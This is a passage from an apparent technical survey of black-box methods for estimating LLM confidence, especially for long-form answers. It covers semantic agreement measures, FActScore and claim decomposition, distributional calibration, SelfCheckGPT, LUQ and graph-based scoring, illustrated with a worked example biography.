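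A related measure, EigV, works as a soft count of distinct meanings. It places the row sums on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, with zeros elsewhere, and computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k).$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $L$, which show how far the answers separate into groups. For this matrix they are about 0, 0.22 and 0.95, so EigV is $1 + 0.78 + 0.05$, or 1.83. EigV would be 1 if all three answers were equivalent and 3 if they had no similarity.

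The third measure, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of $L$ to represent each answer as a point, then measures how far that point is from the centre. With two eigenvectors, both versions of Olympia are 0.41 from the centre and Corinth is 0.82 away. The average distance, 0.54, is the uncertainty of the whole set.

All three measures need many comparisons. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, so the classifier has to run 380 times to cover both directions.

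### Short-answer methods in 2026

Wang and Zhang's June 2026 benchmark compares 24 black-box methods on four current models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. It uses 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA call for open-ended answers, and HotpotQA's questions also require combining several facts. The fourth dataset is the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Methods that needed repeated replies generally got five, and GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended answers.

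The table gives averages over the twelve combinations of model and open-answer dataset for some of the methods.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning, one reply | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Stated distribution over candidates (VPD), one reply | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| Deg | 0.782 | 0.135 |
| Stated distribution over candidates (VPD), several replies | 0.825 | 0.086 |
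| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |

VPD builds on the method of asking for several guesses. The model lists candidate answers along with "None of the above" and gives them probabilities that add up to 1. One such reply ranked answers about as well as semantic entropy did with several samples.

DiNCo and SteerConf both combine stated confidence with agreement between answers. DiNCo checks whether the model also gives high confidence to rival answers. If it gives 0.9 to the answer 1951 and 0.8 to 1954, which can't both be right, DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.7 to get 0.53. It then averages this with the agreement between sampled answers, so an agreement of 0.6 gives a final score of about 0.56. SteerConf repeats the question with prompts that encourage more or less caution. It multiplies the average stated confidence by two factors, one that falls when the stated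 confidence varies between prompts and one that falls when the answers vary.

Wang and Zhang found no method that was best throughout. SteerConf ranked answers best on HotpotQA, DiNCo on CoQA, and VPD with repeated replies on TriviaQA. On the multiple-choice questions, two methods built for a fixed list of options did best, with AUROCs of about 0.86. Hybrids were generally strong, but one called BSDetector had an average AUROC of 0.776 on open answers, slightly below Deg. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini answered 96% of the questions correctly, but SteerConf's prompts that encouraged caution lowered its stated confidence so much that the ECE was 0.44.

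Sampling several replies improved stated confidence more consistently than any particular prompt wording did, raising its average AUROC from 0.722 to 0.808 when the model reasoned first. Among methods that only compare replies, those based on entailment generally did better than those based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Two sentences that differ only in a year can have very similar embeddings even though they contradict each other.

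The ECE figures need more caution than the AUROC figures, because Wang and Zhang had to rescale uncertainty scores such as semantic entropy and Deg. When a method needed tuning, they used 50 held-out questions from each dataset. Someone without labelled questions might get worse calibration from the same method.

The benchmark provides almost no evidence about long answers. Wang and Zhang's overview lists 35 methods and describes only two, LUQ and a graph-based method by Jiang and colleagues, as designed for long text. Neither was among the 24 they tested. They did test SelfCheckGPT, which scores an answer sentence by sentence, but only on the same short-answer questions.

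### Why each method needs a single answer

Sample agreement, the weighted score and Pair-Rank all count how often the same answer appears. This is easy when the answer is a year, but whole biographies almost never match, so each would have a sample agreement of $1/M$ whether or not it was accurate.

Methods that compare candidates also assume that at most one of them is right. VPD makes their probabilities add up to 1, and DiNCo lowers the score of an answer if its rivals look plausible. Four biographies that select different facts could all be accurate, so confidence in one is no reason to doubt the others. A single stated probability needs no comparison between samples, but it still needs one answer that is either right or wrong. If a model states 0.6 for the whole biography of Varnholt, the number might mean that three fifths of the claims are true or that the text has a 60% chance of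 containing no error. (Stated confidence in parts of a long answer needs different prompts.)

Lin and colleagues' measures allow for partial matches, but differences between answers still count as uncertainty. If three accurate biographies mention mostly different facts, and the classifier gives each pair a similarity of 0.1, Deg is $1 - 3.6/9$, or 0.60. That is higher than the 0.42 for the answers about Zeus, one of which named the wrong city.

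Tian and colleagues, who tested only short answers, suggested that future work could break a long answer into a series of short questions. Researchers can then compare the year Varnholt joined the coastal survey across replies, even if the biographies have little else in common.

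## 2023 to 2024: what one score for a long answer can mean

A single score for a long answer is ambiguous, as with the 0.6 for Varnholt's biography. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) distinguish the same two meanings. A score of 80% could mean an 80% chance that the whole answer is correct, or certainty that 80% of it is correct.

These two meanings can give very different scores. Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 0.95 chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, while the expected share of true claims is 0.95. The 0.36 is more useful to someone who wants to publish the answer unedited, and the 0.95 to someone who plans to correct it, because it implies one error on average.

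### Claims in one answer are not independent

The expected share of true claims in an answer is the average of the claims' probabilities, whether or not the claims are independent. The chance that all of them are true depends heavily on how errors cluster. With 20 claims that each have a 0.95 chance of being true, that chance is 0.95 if the claims are always either all true or all false, but 0 if every answer has exactly one error, equally likely to be in any claim.

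Errors cluster partly because the claims in an answer share a topic. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked biographies by ChatGPT and found that the share of claims supported by Wikipedia fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Suppose half of all answers are on familiar topics, where each claim has a 0.99 chance of being true, and half are on unfamiliar ones, where it has a 0.91 chance. The average is still 0.95, but 0.48 of 20-claim answers have no errors, compared with 0.36 when every claim has a 0.95 chance.

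An early error can also cause later ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly, and the models then justified those answers with further false claims. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%, so they made some of these claims only because they had already given a wrong answer.

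The evidence on how far errors spread is mixed. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, put five related questions into one prompt and tested 16 models with up to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth, and from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row. A run of wrong answers may just mean that the model has little information about the topic, so this result doesn't show that one error caused the next.

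Editing the text is a better test of whether early errors cause later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, put errors into the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies and let the model continue. The second sentence's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the text after the first sentence was no less accurate overall. Biographies of 500 words were less accurate than those of 100 (90.5% compared with 94.5%), but they attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it knows well. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, made similar edits in a task where models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. Corrupting earlier letters made later ones less accurate. Errors may spread more easily through a repetitive sequence than through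 a biography, where each sentence can draw on separate facts.

### FActScore and LongFact

FActScore measures the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues calculated it in three steps:

1. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-assisted PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people, and set aside refusals.
2. InstructGPT split each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. Human annotators corrected the result, splitting the model's facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.
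3. Other annotators looked for each fact in the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

If $A_y$ is the list of claims in answer $y$ and $K$ is the source, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}\{a \text{ is supported by } K\}.$$

The average share of supported claims was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 claims in eight sentences, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

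FActScore requires an outside source, whereas a confidence score is an estimate of the result made before anyone checks. If Wikipedia had a complete article on Ilse Varnholt, her biography would have a FActScore of 0.6. If the article left out her degree, the score would fall to 0.4, even though the claim about her degree is true. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims about lesser-known people, they found support for three.

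The formula also gives every claim equal weight, and it assumes that the source is consistent and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a claim. The researchers chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions.

LongFact, a 2024 set of questions written by GPT-4, covers 38 topics. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports that it has 1,140 questions. LongFact's checker, SAFE, uses Google Search instead of a single Wikipedia article. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, decides whether the claim is relevant, runs up to five searches, and judges whether the results support it.

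Zhao and colleagues compared the checkers on 786 claims from biographies, which three people with full internet access had labelled. "BAFE", the checker Zhao and colleagues built, searches Google only for claims that a Wikipedia page does not support.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
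| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checks claims against only one page. For example, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't include the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the page on the film does. The test used only biographies, so it is weak evidence of SAFE's accuracy on the other topics in LongFact. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that LongFact's questions often draw vague, generic answers. The paper's larger question set, LongFact++, adds biographies, legal cases and requests for citations.

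### The faults of decomposition

The definition of an atomic claim is disputed. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) proposes that an atomic claim should state a fact that cannot be divided further without losing meaning, and should be verifiable without the surrounding text.

The claim that Varnholt joined the Danish coastal survey in 1951 fails this test because it combines two assertions, that she joined and that she did so in 1951. Splitting it would produce one true claim and one false one. Four of six claims would then be true, so the biography's score would rise from 0.60 to 0.67 without any change to the text.

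Automatic methods also split text inconsistently. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several on a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock, and none separated the date in it into day, month and year. The examples in a prompt seemed to affect the split more than the instructions did.

Splitting an answer too finely causes other problems. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows that SAFE turned a remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, including that Longwood House is a place. Trivial claims like this raise the score, and overlap means the same fact is counted several times. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims further before comparing them with a document didn't consistently make checking more accurate, and took two to four times as much computation.

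Some statements lose their meaning when split into parts. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Checking that the impeachment happened would not show that it set this precedent.

Subjective statements have no clear truth value. One biography called the actor Chadwick Boseman a pioneer, and annotators disagreed on whether Wikipedia supported this. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims about events or states. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. *TriQua* (2026) also tells the model to extract only objective statements. But a strict filter can leave out real claims, which then get no score. *DecMetrics* (2025) tests for such omissions by using an entailment model to judge whether the extracted claims together cover the original text.

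Precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, also ignores omissions. A reply that contained only Varnholt's birthplace would have a perfect FActScore. VeriScore therefore combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, using a measure from SAFE:

$$P = \frac{S}{|A_y|}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{k},\,1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$S$ is the number of supported claims and $k$ is the number needed for full recall. Song and colleagues set $k$ to the median number of claims in all models' answers to that type of question. If $k$ is 6, the full Varnholt biography scores 0.55 and the birthplace alone scores 0.29. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims. VeriScore favours long answers and counts facts regardless of their importance. *VeriFact* (2025) instead compares answers with a list of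 reference facts, but gaps in the list make recall look too low.

The last source of error is the judge. When Song and colleagues gave people search results for 320 claims, the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left the rest undecided. A label of "unsupported" therefore often means the evidence was missing, and a good confidence score may look wrong when it is high for such a claim.

Errors by an automatic judge can also cancel out in the average. Min and colleagues tested two judges on ChatGPT's biographies, both with access to Wikipedia passages. One used ChatGPT, and the other combined a small Llama model with a separate check of word probabilities. The table shows how well each judge identified unsupported claims (an F1 of 100 is perfect) and its estimate of the FActScore, which people put at 58.3%.

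| Judge | F1 on unsupported claims | Estimated FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.2 | 65.1% |
| Llama with second check | 70.5 | 58.7% |

The Llama judge was better for measuring a model's overall accuracy, but the ChatGPT judge gave better labels for individual claims. Tests of claim-level confidence need accurate individual labels. Amit and colleagues also note that a judge that shares biases with a confidence score can distort the score's AUROC.

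### Confidence as a distribution

Huang and colleagues replace the single number with a probability for each degree of correctness. For example, a model might give a 10% chance that its answer deserves 3 out of 5, a 60% chance of 4 and a 30% chance of 5. This distribution gives both the expected grade, which is 4.2 out of 5, or 0.84, and the chance of a perfect grade, which is only 0.3.

They have two main ways to get the distribution:

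- In repeated self-evaluation, the model grades its own answer ten times from 0 to 5, and the share of each grade becomes its probability. If seven grades are 4 and three are 5, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.
- In pairwise agreement, the model answers the question ten times. The method compares the first answer with each of the others and treats the similarities as possible degrees of correctness.

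For an answer $A$ and $N$ other answers $A^j$, pairwise agreement gives degree $s$ the probability

$$P_C(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{Sim}(A, A^j)=s\}.$$

The measure of similarity depends on the task. It can be the share of factual claims, sentences or named entities that reappear, or a language model's overall rating. Both methods work with text alone.

Ordinary ECE assumes that each answer is right or wrong. Huang and colleagues extend it to degrees of correctness with ECE-M. Let $Y$ be the actual degree and $h(A,s)$ the confidence that answer $A$ has degree $s$. Then

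$$\mathrm{ECE}(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\Pr(Y=s \mid h(A,s)) - h(A,s)|\,\bigr],$$

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_s \Pr(Y=s)\,\mathrm{ECE}(s).$$

The first formula gives the calibration error for one degree of correctness. The second averages these errors, weighting each degree by how often it occurs. The researchers also report the correlation between expected confidence and expected correctness across answers, which shows whether better answers tend to get higher confidence.

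They tested five models, from Llama 2 13B to GPT-3.5-turbo, on four datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous questions whose answers should cover several interpretations, QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists of items, ELI5 contains questions that need simple explanations, and CNNDM contains news articles to summarize. The table compares the two methods with sentence likelihood, which is based on the probability the model assigns to its text. All figures are percentages averaged over the models.

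| Dataset | Measure | Sentence likelihood | Repeated self-evaluation | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Correlation | 0.7 | 16.3 | 46.8 |
| | ECE-M | 28.2 | 29.0 | 18.3 |
| QAMPARI | Correlation | 10.9 | 21.9 | 39.1 |
| | ECE-M | 27.4 | 42.8 | 26.2 |
| ELI5 | Correlation | −11.9 | 26.9 | 24.9 |
| | ECE-M | 29.6 | 31.2 | 24.9 |
| CNNDM | Correlation | −7.5 | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| | ECE-M | 77.2 | 15.2 | 64.5 |

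Pairwise agreement ranked answers best on ASQA and QAMPARI, where similarity can depend on specific facts. Self-evaluation was slightly better on explanations and summaries. On ASQA, the average correlation across models was 46.8% for pairwise agreement and 0.7% for sentence likelihood. Sentence likelihood was a very weak baseline because long texts have such low probabilities that it typically put all its confidence on the lowest grade. The correlation for pairwise agreement also varied widely between models, from 58.2% for Vicuna 13B to only 30.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave the best answers.

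Sentence likelihood nevertheless had a slightly better ECE-M on ASQA than self-evaluation, probably because of the weighting in the formula. Suppose a method always predicts a grade of 0, but the actual grades are spread evenly from 1 to 5. Each grade from 1 to 5 has a calibration error of 0.2 and a weight of 0.2, so ECE-M is $5 \times 0.04$, or 0.2. The much larger error at grade 0 has no weight because no answer gets that grade. On CNNDM, where most summaries got about 4 out of 5, sentence likelihood had an ECE-M of 77.2%.

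The grades are approximate. GPT-4 assigned them for every dataset except QAMPARI, and its grades had a 76.2% correlation with human grades on ASQA and 71.5% on ELI5. Its instructions for ASQA covered relevance and completeness as well as accuracy, so a grade of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean that 80% of the claims are true. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) instead evaluates a whole answer by whether a reader who uses it to answer related questions makes calibrated forecasts.

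### Scores for claims, sentences and whole answers

The most useful unit depends on what the user can do with the score. The table counts a sentence or answer as correct only if everything in it is true.

| Unit scored | Correct in the Varnholt biography | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 3 of 5 | Check, correct or remove one statement |
| Sentence | 1 of 3 | Highlight or remove a passage |
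| Whole answer | 0 of 1 | Accept it, reject it or ask a stronger model |

Whole-answer scores are useful for deciding which model should answer a question. Huang and colleagues had Llama 2 13B answer questions from ASQA and QAMPARI, then sent the questions with low-confidence answers to GPT-4. With the same number of GPT-4 calls, scoring confidence by pairwise agreement generally produced more good answers than the other methods.

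Sentence scores are easy to show in the text and don't require extracting claims, but removing a sentence that mixes true and false claims, such as the one about Varnholt's career, also removes the true ones.

Scores for individual claims can save the most work. The two students needed five minutes per claim for *HalluHard*. At that rate, checking all 35 claims in a typical ChatGPT biography would take almost three hours, while checking the five with the lowest scores would take 25 minutes. *EAVer* (2026) automates a similar choice by rating its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low, grouping the claims by subject, and searching only for groups with at least one medium or low rating. It can therefore miss an error in a claim it rated high.

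An answer score can also combine claim scores, for example by averaging them. In *Atomic Calibration*, answer scores built from the best claim-level method had an ECE of 0.056 on biographies by Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.37 or more for four methods that scored the whole answer. The same claim scores had an ECE of 0.10 when tested claim by claim. Errors in individual scores can cancel out across an answer, so good calibration for answers doesn't guarantee good calibration for claims.

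A user also needs scores that rank the claims within one answer to decide which ones to check. Suppose nine of ten claims are true in an easy answer and five of ten in a hard one, and a method gives every claim in the first answer 0.9 and every claim in the second 0.5. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC over all 20 claims is 0.74 (counting ties as half). But their AUROC within either answer is 0.5, so the user can't use them to choose which claim to check first.

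Amit and colleagues found that when scores ranked the smallest units within a single answer, such as one number in a matrix, AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. Across answers, scores ranked whole lines more accurately than they ranked these small units. Their tasks had exact solutions, and most of the scores came from token probabilities, so black-box scores for claims in ordinary prose could do better or worse.

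## 2023 to 2024: scoring claims by agreement across repeated answers

Most black-box methods for long answers rest on the assumption that a fact the model has learned well should recur each time it answers the same prompt, while an invented detail should change from one answer to the next.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, illustrate this with biographies by the model Yi-34B-Chat. Three biographies of the actor Jonathan Haagensen gave three different birth dates, and one made him Danish while the other two made him Brazilian. Three biographies of Chadwick Boseman were much more alike. They gave the same university, the same date of death and most of the same films, but one said he was born in November 1976 and two said November 1977. All three said he died in August 2020 at 43, which fits only the 1976 date. The variation was a correct sign that the birth year was doubtful, but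 the majority answer was wrong.

### Counting support for each claim

The most direct method counts how many other answers support a claim. Short answers can be matched with each other, but here a classifier or a language model has to judge whether a whole answer entails the claim. With $m$ further answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to the same prompt, the score of claim $s$ is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\{y_j \Rightarrow s\},$$

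where the arrow means "entails". A classifier's entailment probability can replace the yes-or-no judgement.

Suppose the user asks for five more biographies of Ilse Varnholt, labeled A to E. Biography A also mentions a teaching post in Copenhagen, and biography D mentions that she published tide tables.

| Claim | A | B | C | D | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Born in Aarhus | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
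| 2. Studied civil engineering | yes | omitted | omitted | yes | omitted | 0.4 |
| 3. Joined the survey in 1951 (false) | 1954 | yes | 1954 | omitted | yes | 0.4 |
| 4. Developed a storm surge method | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| 5. Received the Halvorsen Medal (false) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the method flags claims 2 and 3. It catches the wrong year but also flags the true claim about her degree, which no biography contradicts. It misses the false claim about the medal because every biography repeats it. Counting typically fails in these two ways, and later methods try to fix both.

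### Comparing sentences with sampled answers

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, scored sentences rather than claims. They took one main answer at temperature 0, sampled $N$ more at temperature 1, and compared each sentence $r_i$ of the main answer with each sample $S^n$. The result is an inconsistency score, usually between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the sentence is probably false. They tried five ways of making the comparison:

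- BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are, using embeddings of their words. The method finds the most similar sentence $s_k^n$ in each sample and computes $1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \max_k \mathcal{B}(r_i, s_k^n)$.
- In the question-answering version, one model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. Another answers them twice, once from the main answer and once from each sample. The basic score is the share of answers that don't match.
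- The unigram version counts words in the samples and the main answer, and takes the negative logarithm of the frequency of the sentence's rarest word. This score has no upper limit.
- The entailment version uses a classifier that computes a raw value for entailment, $z_e$, and one for contradiction, $z_c$. It averages $\frac{\exp(z_c)}{\exp(z_e)+\exp(z_c)}$ over the samples.
- In the prompt version, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. "No" counts as 1, "Yes" as 0 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average.

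In the Varnholt example, only B and E support the whole second sentence, which contains the year and the storm surge method, so the prompt version gives it an inconsistency of 3/5, or 0.6. The first sentence also gets 0.6 because only A and D include her degree, and the medal sentence gets 0.

Manakul and colleagues tested the methods on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), most of them about people, and drew 20 samples for each. Human annotators labelled 1,908 sentences and found major inaccuracies in 40%, minor ones in 33% and none in 27%. The baselines included token probabilities from GPT-3 and from LLaMA 30B, a stand-in for GPT-3 that the researchers could run themselves.

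The measure of detection is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are really false, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random scores would get a value equal to the share of false sentences in the data, so 73 in the first column below is no better than chance. The second column covers a harder task, finding major inaccuracies in passages that are not entirely invented. The last column gives the correlation between average scores and human labels for whole passages.

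| Method | All false sentences | Major inaccuracies | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-3, mean token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, lowest token probability | 87.5 | 35.9 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA, mean entropy | 80.8 | 39.0 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 0.61 |
| Unigram | 85.6 | 41.0 | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 45.2 | 0.74 |
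| Prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 0.78 |

The best black-box methods did better than GPT-3's own probabilities, which was the most important result for users who see only text. However, newer models have since replaced GPT-3, and the passages had far more errors than current models would make. The score of 93.4 is also less impressive than it looks, because 73% of the sentences were false. On the harder task, the prompt version was well above chance but far from reliable. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the prompt version's passage correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76.

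### Scoring a whole answer with entailment

Zhang and colleagues wanted a score for the whole answer. Their method, LUQ, treats every answer in turn as the one to check:

1. Generate the main answer and $n$ further answers to the same prompt.
2. Split an answer $r_i$ into sentences $s_1, \dots, s_J$. A classifier estimates the probability that another answer $r'$ entails each sentence, and the average is the support that $r'$ gives to $r_i$.
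3. Average this support over all the other answers to get the confidence in $r_i$.
4. Repeat for every answer, and average the shortfalls from 1 to get the uncertainty for the prompt.

In symbols, with $l_e$ and $l_c$ for the classifier's raw values for entailment and contradiction,

$$P(\text{entail} \mid s_j, r') = \frac{\exp(l_e)}{\exp(l_e)+\exp(l_c)}, \qquad \mathcal{S}(r_i, r') = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} P(\text{entail} \mid s_j, r'),$$

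$$C(x, r_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r' \neq r_i}\mathcal{S}(r_i, r'), \qquad U(x) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i}\bigl(1 - C(x, r_i)\bigr).$$

Zhang and colleagues prefer entailment to the absence of contradiction because an answer can avoid contradicting a sentence simply by being about something else. But their formula, like SelfCheckGPT's, leaves out the classifier's third option, "neutral", so the entailment and contradiction probabilities always add up to 1 and the preference makes no difference. If a biography omits Varnholt's degree, the classifier might give 0.95 to neutral, 0.03 to contradiction and 0.02 to entailment. LUQ would then compute an entailment probability of 0.4 from the last two numbers, which are too small to mean much. LUQ differs from SelfCheckGPT's entailment version by averaging over all the answers instead of checking only the main one.

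There are two variants. LUQ-Atomic uses ChatGPT to split each answer into claims and scores these instead of sentences. LUQ-Pair compares each sentence with every single sentence of the other answer and keeps the highest entailment probability, because classifiers work better on short texts:

$$P(\text{entail} \mid s_j, r') = \max_{s' \in r'} P(\text{entail} \mid s_j, s').$$

The main experiment used biographies written by six models, which newer ones have since replaced. The answers averaged more than 200 words. The table shows the correlation between uncertainty and the main answer's FActScore, so values closer to −1 are better.

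| Model | SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | LUQ | LUQ-Pair | LUQ-Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.531 | −0.604 | −0.613 | −0.635 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.651 | −0.713 | −0.728 | −0.756 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.845 | −0.851 | −0.861 | −0.872 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | −0.703 | −0.738 | −0.761 | −0.796 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.756 | −0.776 | −0.805 | −0.836 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.668 | −0.718 | −0.729 | −0.757 |

Methods designed for short answers did much worse. Deg had a correlation of −0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.22 for GPT-3.5, partly because long texts about the same person all look similar when compared whole. On a second dataset, which covered 180 diseases, LUQ had correlations of −0.67 for GPT-3.5 and −0.71 for Yi-34B-Chat, again stronger than SelfCheckGPT's.

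LUQ-Atomic did best for every model, but it may have had an advantage because it used ChatGPT to split the answers, as did FActScore, the measure of truth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the gain would remain with a different way of splitting.

The correlations show that LUQ scores can be used to identify which people a model writes about accurately. Much of the correlation may come from how well known the people are, since answers about more prominent people were more accurate and more consistent. The experiment didn't test whether the scores can be used to find false claims within a single biography. The correlation was weakest for GPT-4, which declined to answer about 13% of the prompts, including roughly 30% of those about the most obscure people. The remaining biographies varied less in accuracy, so there was less variation for the score to predict.

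At low temperatures, the answers were too similar to show much of the model's uncertainty, while at very high temperatures they differed so much that few sentences had support in the other answers. Using more samples strengthened the correlation.

### Claims and answers as a graph

Counting produces many ties. Five samples allow only six different scores, and claims 2 and 3 of the Varnholt biography both get 0.4. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, separate such claims by looking at which other claims appear alongside them:

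1. Collect the main answer and the further samples.
2. Split several of the answers into claims and merge them into one list without duplicates. A language model adds a claim only if no claim on the list already entails it.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each answer and each claim, and a line between an answer and a claim if the answer entails the claim.
4. Score each claim by how central it is in the graph.

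Counting is the simplest measure of centrality, the number of lines that meet at a claim. The most successful alternative was closeness, which is higher when a claim is fewer steps away from everything else. If $V$ is the set of all points and $d(v,u)$ the number of lines on the shortest path between $v$ and $u$, the closeness of claim $v$ in a connected graph is

$$C_C(v) = \frac{|V|-1}{\sum_{u \in V} d(v,u)}.$$

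The Varnholt graph has six answers (the original and A to E) and eight claims. Three of the claims are new: the year 1954, the teaching post and the tide tables. Two claims in the same answer are two steps apart. Any other two are four steps apart, because the path between them can go through claim 1, which is in every answer. The distances for the two tied claims are as follows.

| Distance to | Claim 2, degree (true) | Claim 3, 1951 (false) |
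|---|---|---|
| Answers that include it | 3 × 1 | 3 × 1 |
| Other answers | 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 |
| Claims that share an answer with it | 7 × 2 | 4 × 2 |
| Other claims | 0 | 3 × 4 |
| Total | 26 | 32 |
| Closeness, 13 / total | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The degree now ranks above the wrong year because it appears in biographies that contain a wider range of other claims. Bouchard and colleagues scale closeness to a maximum of 1 by dividing the smallest possible total distance by the actual total. The smallest possible total here is 20, so the degree scores 0.77 and the wrong year 0.63. The medal still scores 1.

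This result depends on where the extra details happened to appear. If B had mentioned the teaching post and E the tide tables, the totals would have been 30 for the degree and 28 for the wrong year, and the false claim would have ranked higher. Whether closeness helps therefore has to be tested. Jiang and colleagues found that false claims tended to be further from other claims in their graphs, which explains why closeness worked in their tests.

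The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, all of which newer models have since replaced. The prompts asked for biographies of 100 people from FActScore and for paragraphs about 100 subjects from PopQA, a more varied dataset. Settings averaged over 2,000 claims each, and GPT-4-Turbo labelled the claims using Wikipedia. The table gives AUROC with ten answers per prompt. The stated-confidence baseline asked the model about each claim separately.

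| Dataset | Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Stated confidence | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.675 |
| | Count | 0.852 | 0.839 | 0.829 |
| | Count plus stated confidence | 0.879 | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| | Closeness | 0.898 | 0.855 | 0.867 |
| PopQA | Stated confidence | 0.623 | 0.640 | 0.663 |
| | Count | 0.789 | 0.771 | 0.756 |
| | Count plus stated confidence | 0.794 | 0.762 | 0.775 |
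| | Closeness | 0.809 | 0.800 | 0.784 |

Closeness was best in every column, but counting also did well. Some of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties. Ties are more common with five answers than with ten, and closeness had a larger lead over counting with five, for all three models on both datasets. More elaborate graph measures can also do worse than plain counting, as three other centrality measures did on GPT-4's biographies, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80. On a third dataset, Natural Questions, closeness and counting were nearly equal.

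The claims in this test came from several answers to each prompt, not only the main one. They would include details that appeared in a single sample, which any agreement score can easily mark as doubtful. The figures could therefore overstate how well such scores work for a user checking one answer. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the method assumes claims make sense on their own, which isn't always true. They then filtered out low-scoring claims and had a model write a new answer from the rest.

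### Turning claims into questions

Counting and closeness both treat an omission as a lack of support. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by asking the model directly about each claim. They first considered regenerating each sentence from the text before it, but the new sentences often changed the subject, for example from a person's family to their profession. Their long-form version of semantic entropy works as follows:

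1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving away its content.
3. The original model gives three new short answers to each question.
4. An entailment classifier groups these answers and the original claim by meaning. Two answers share a group if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.
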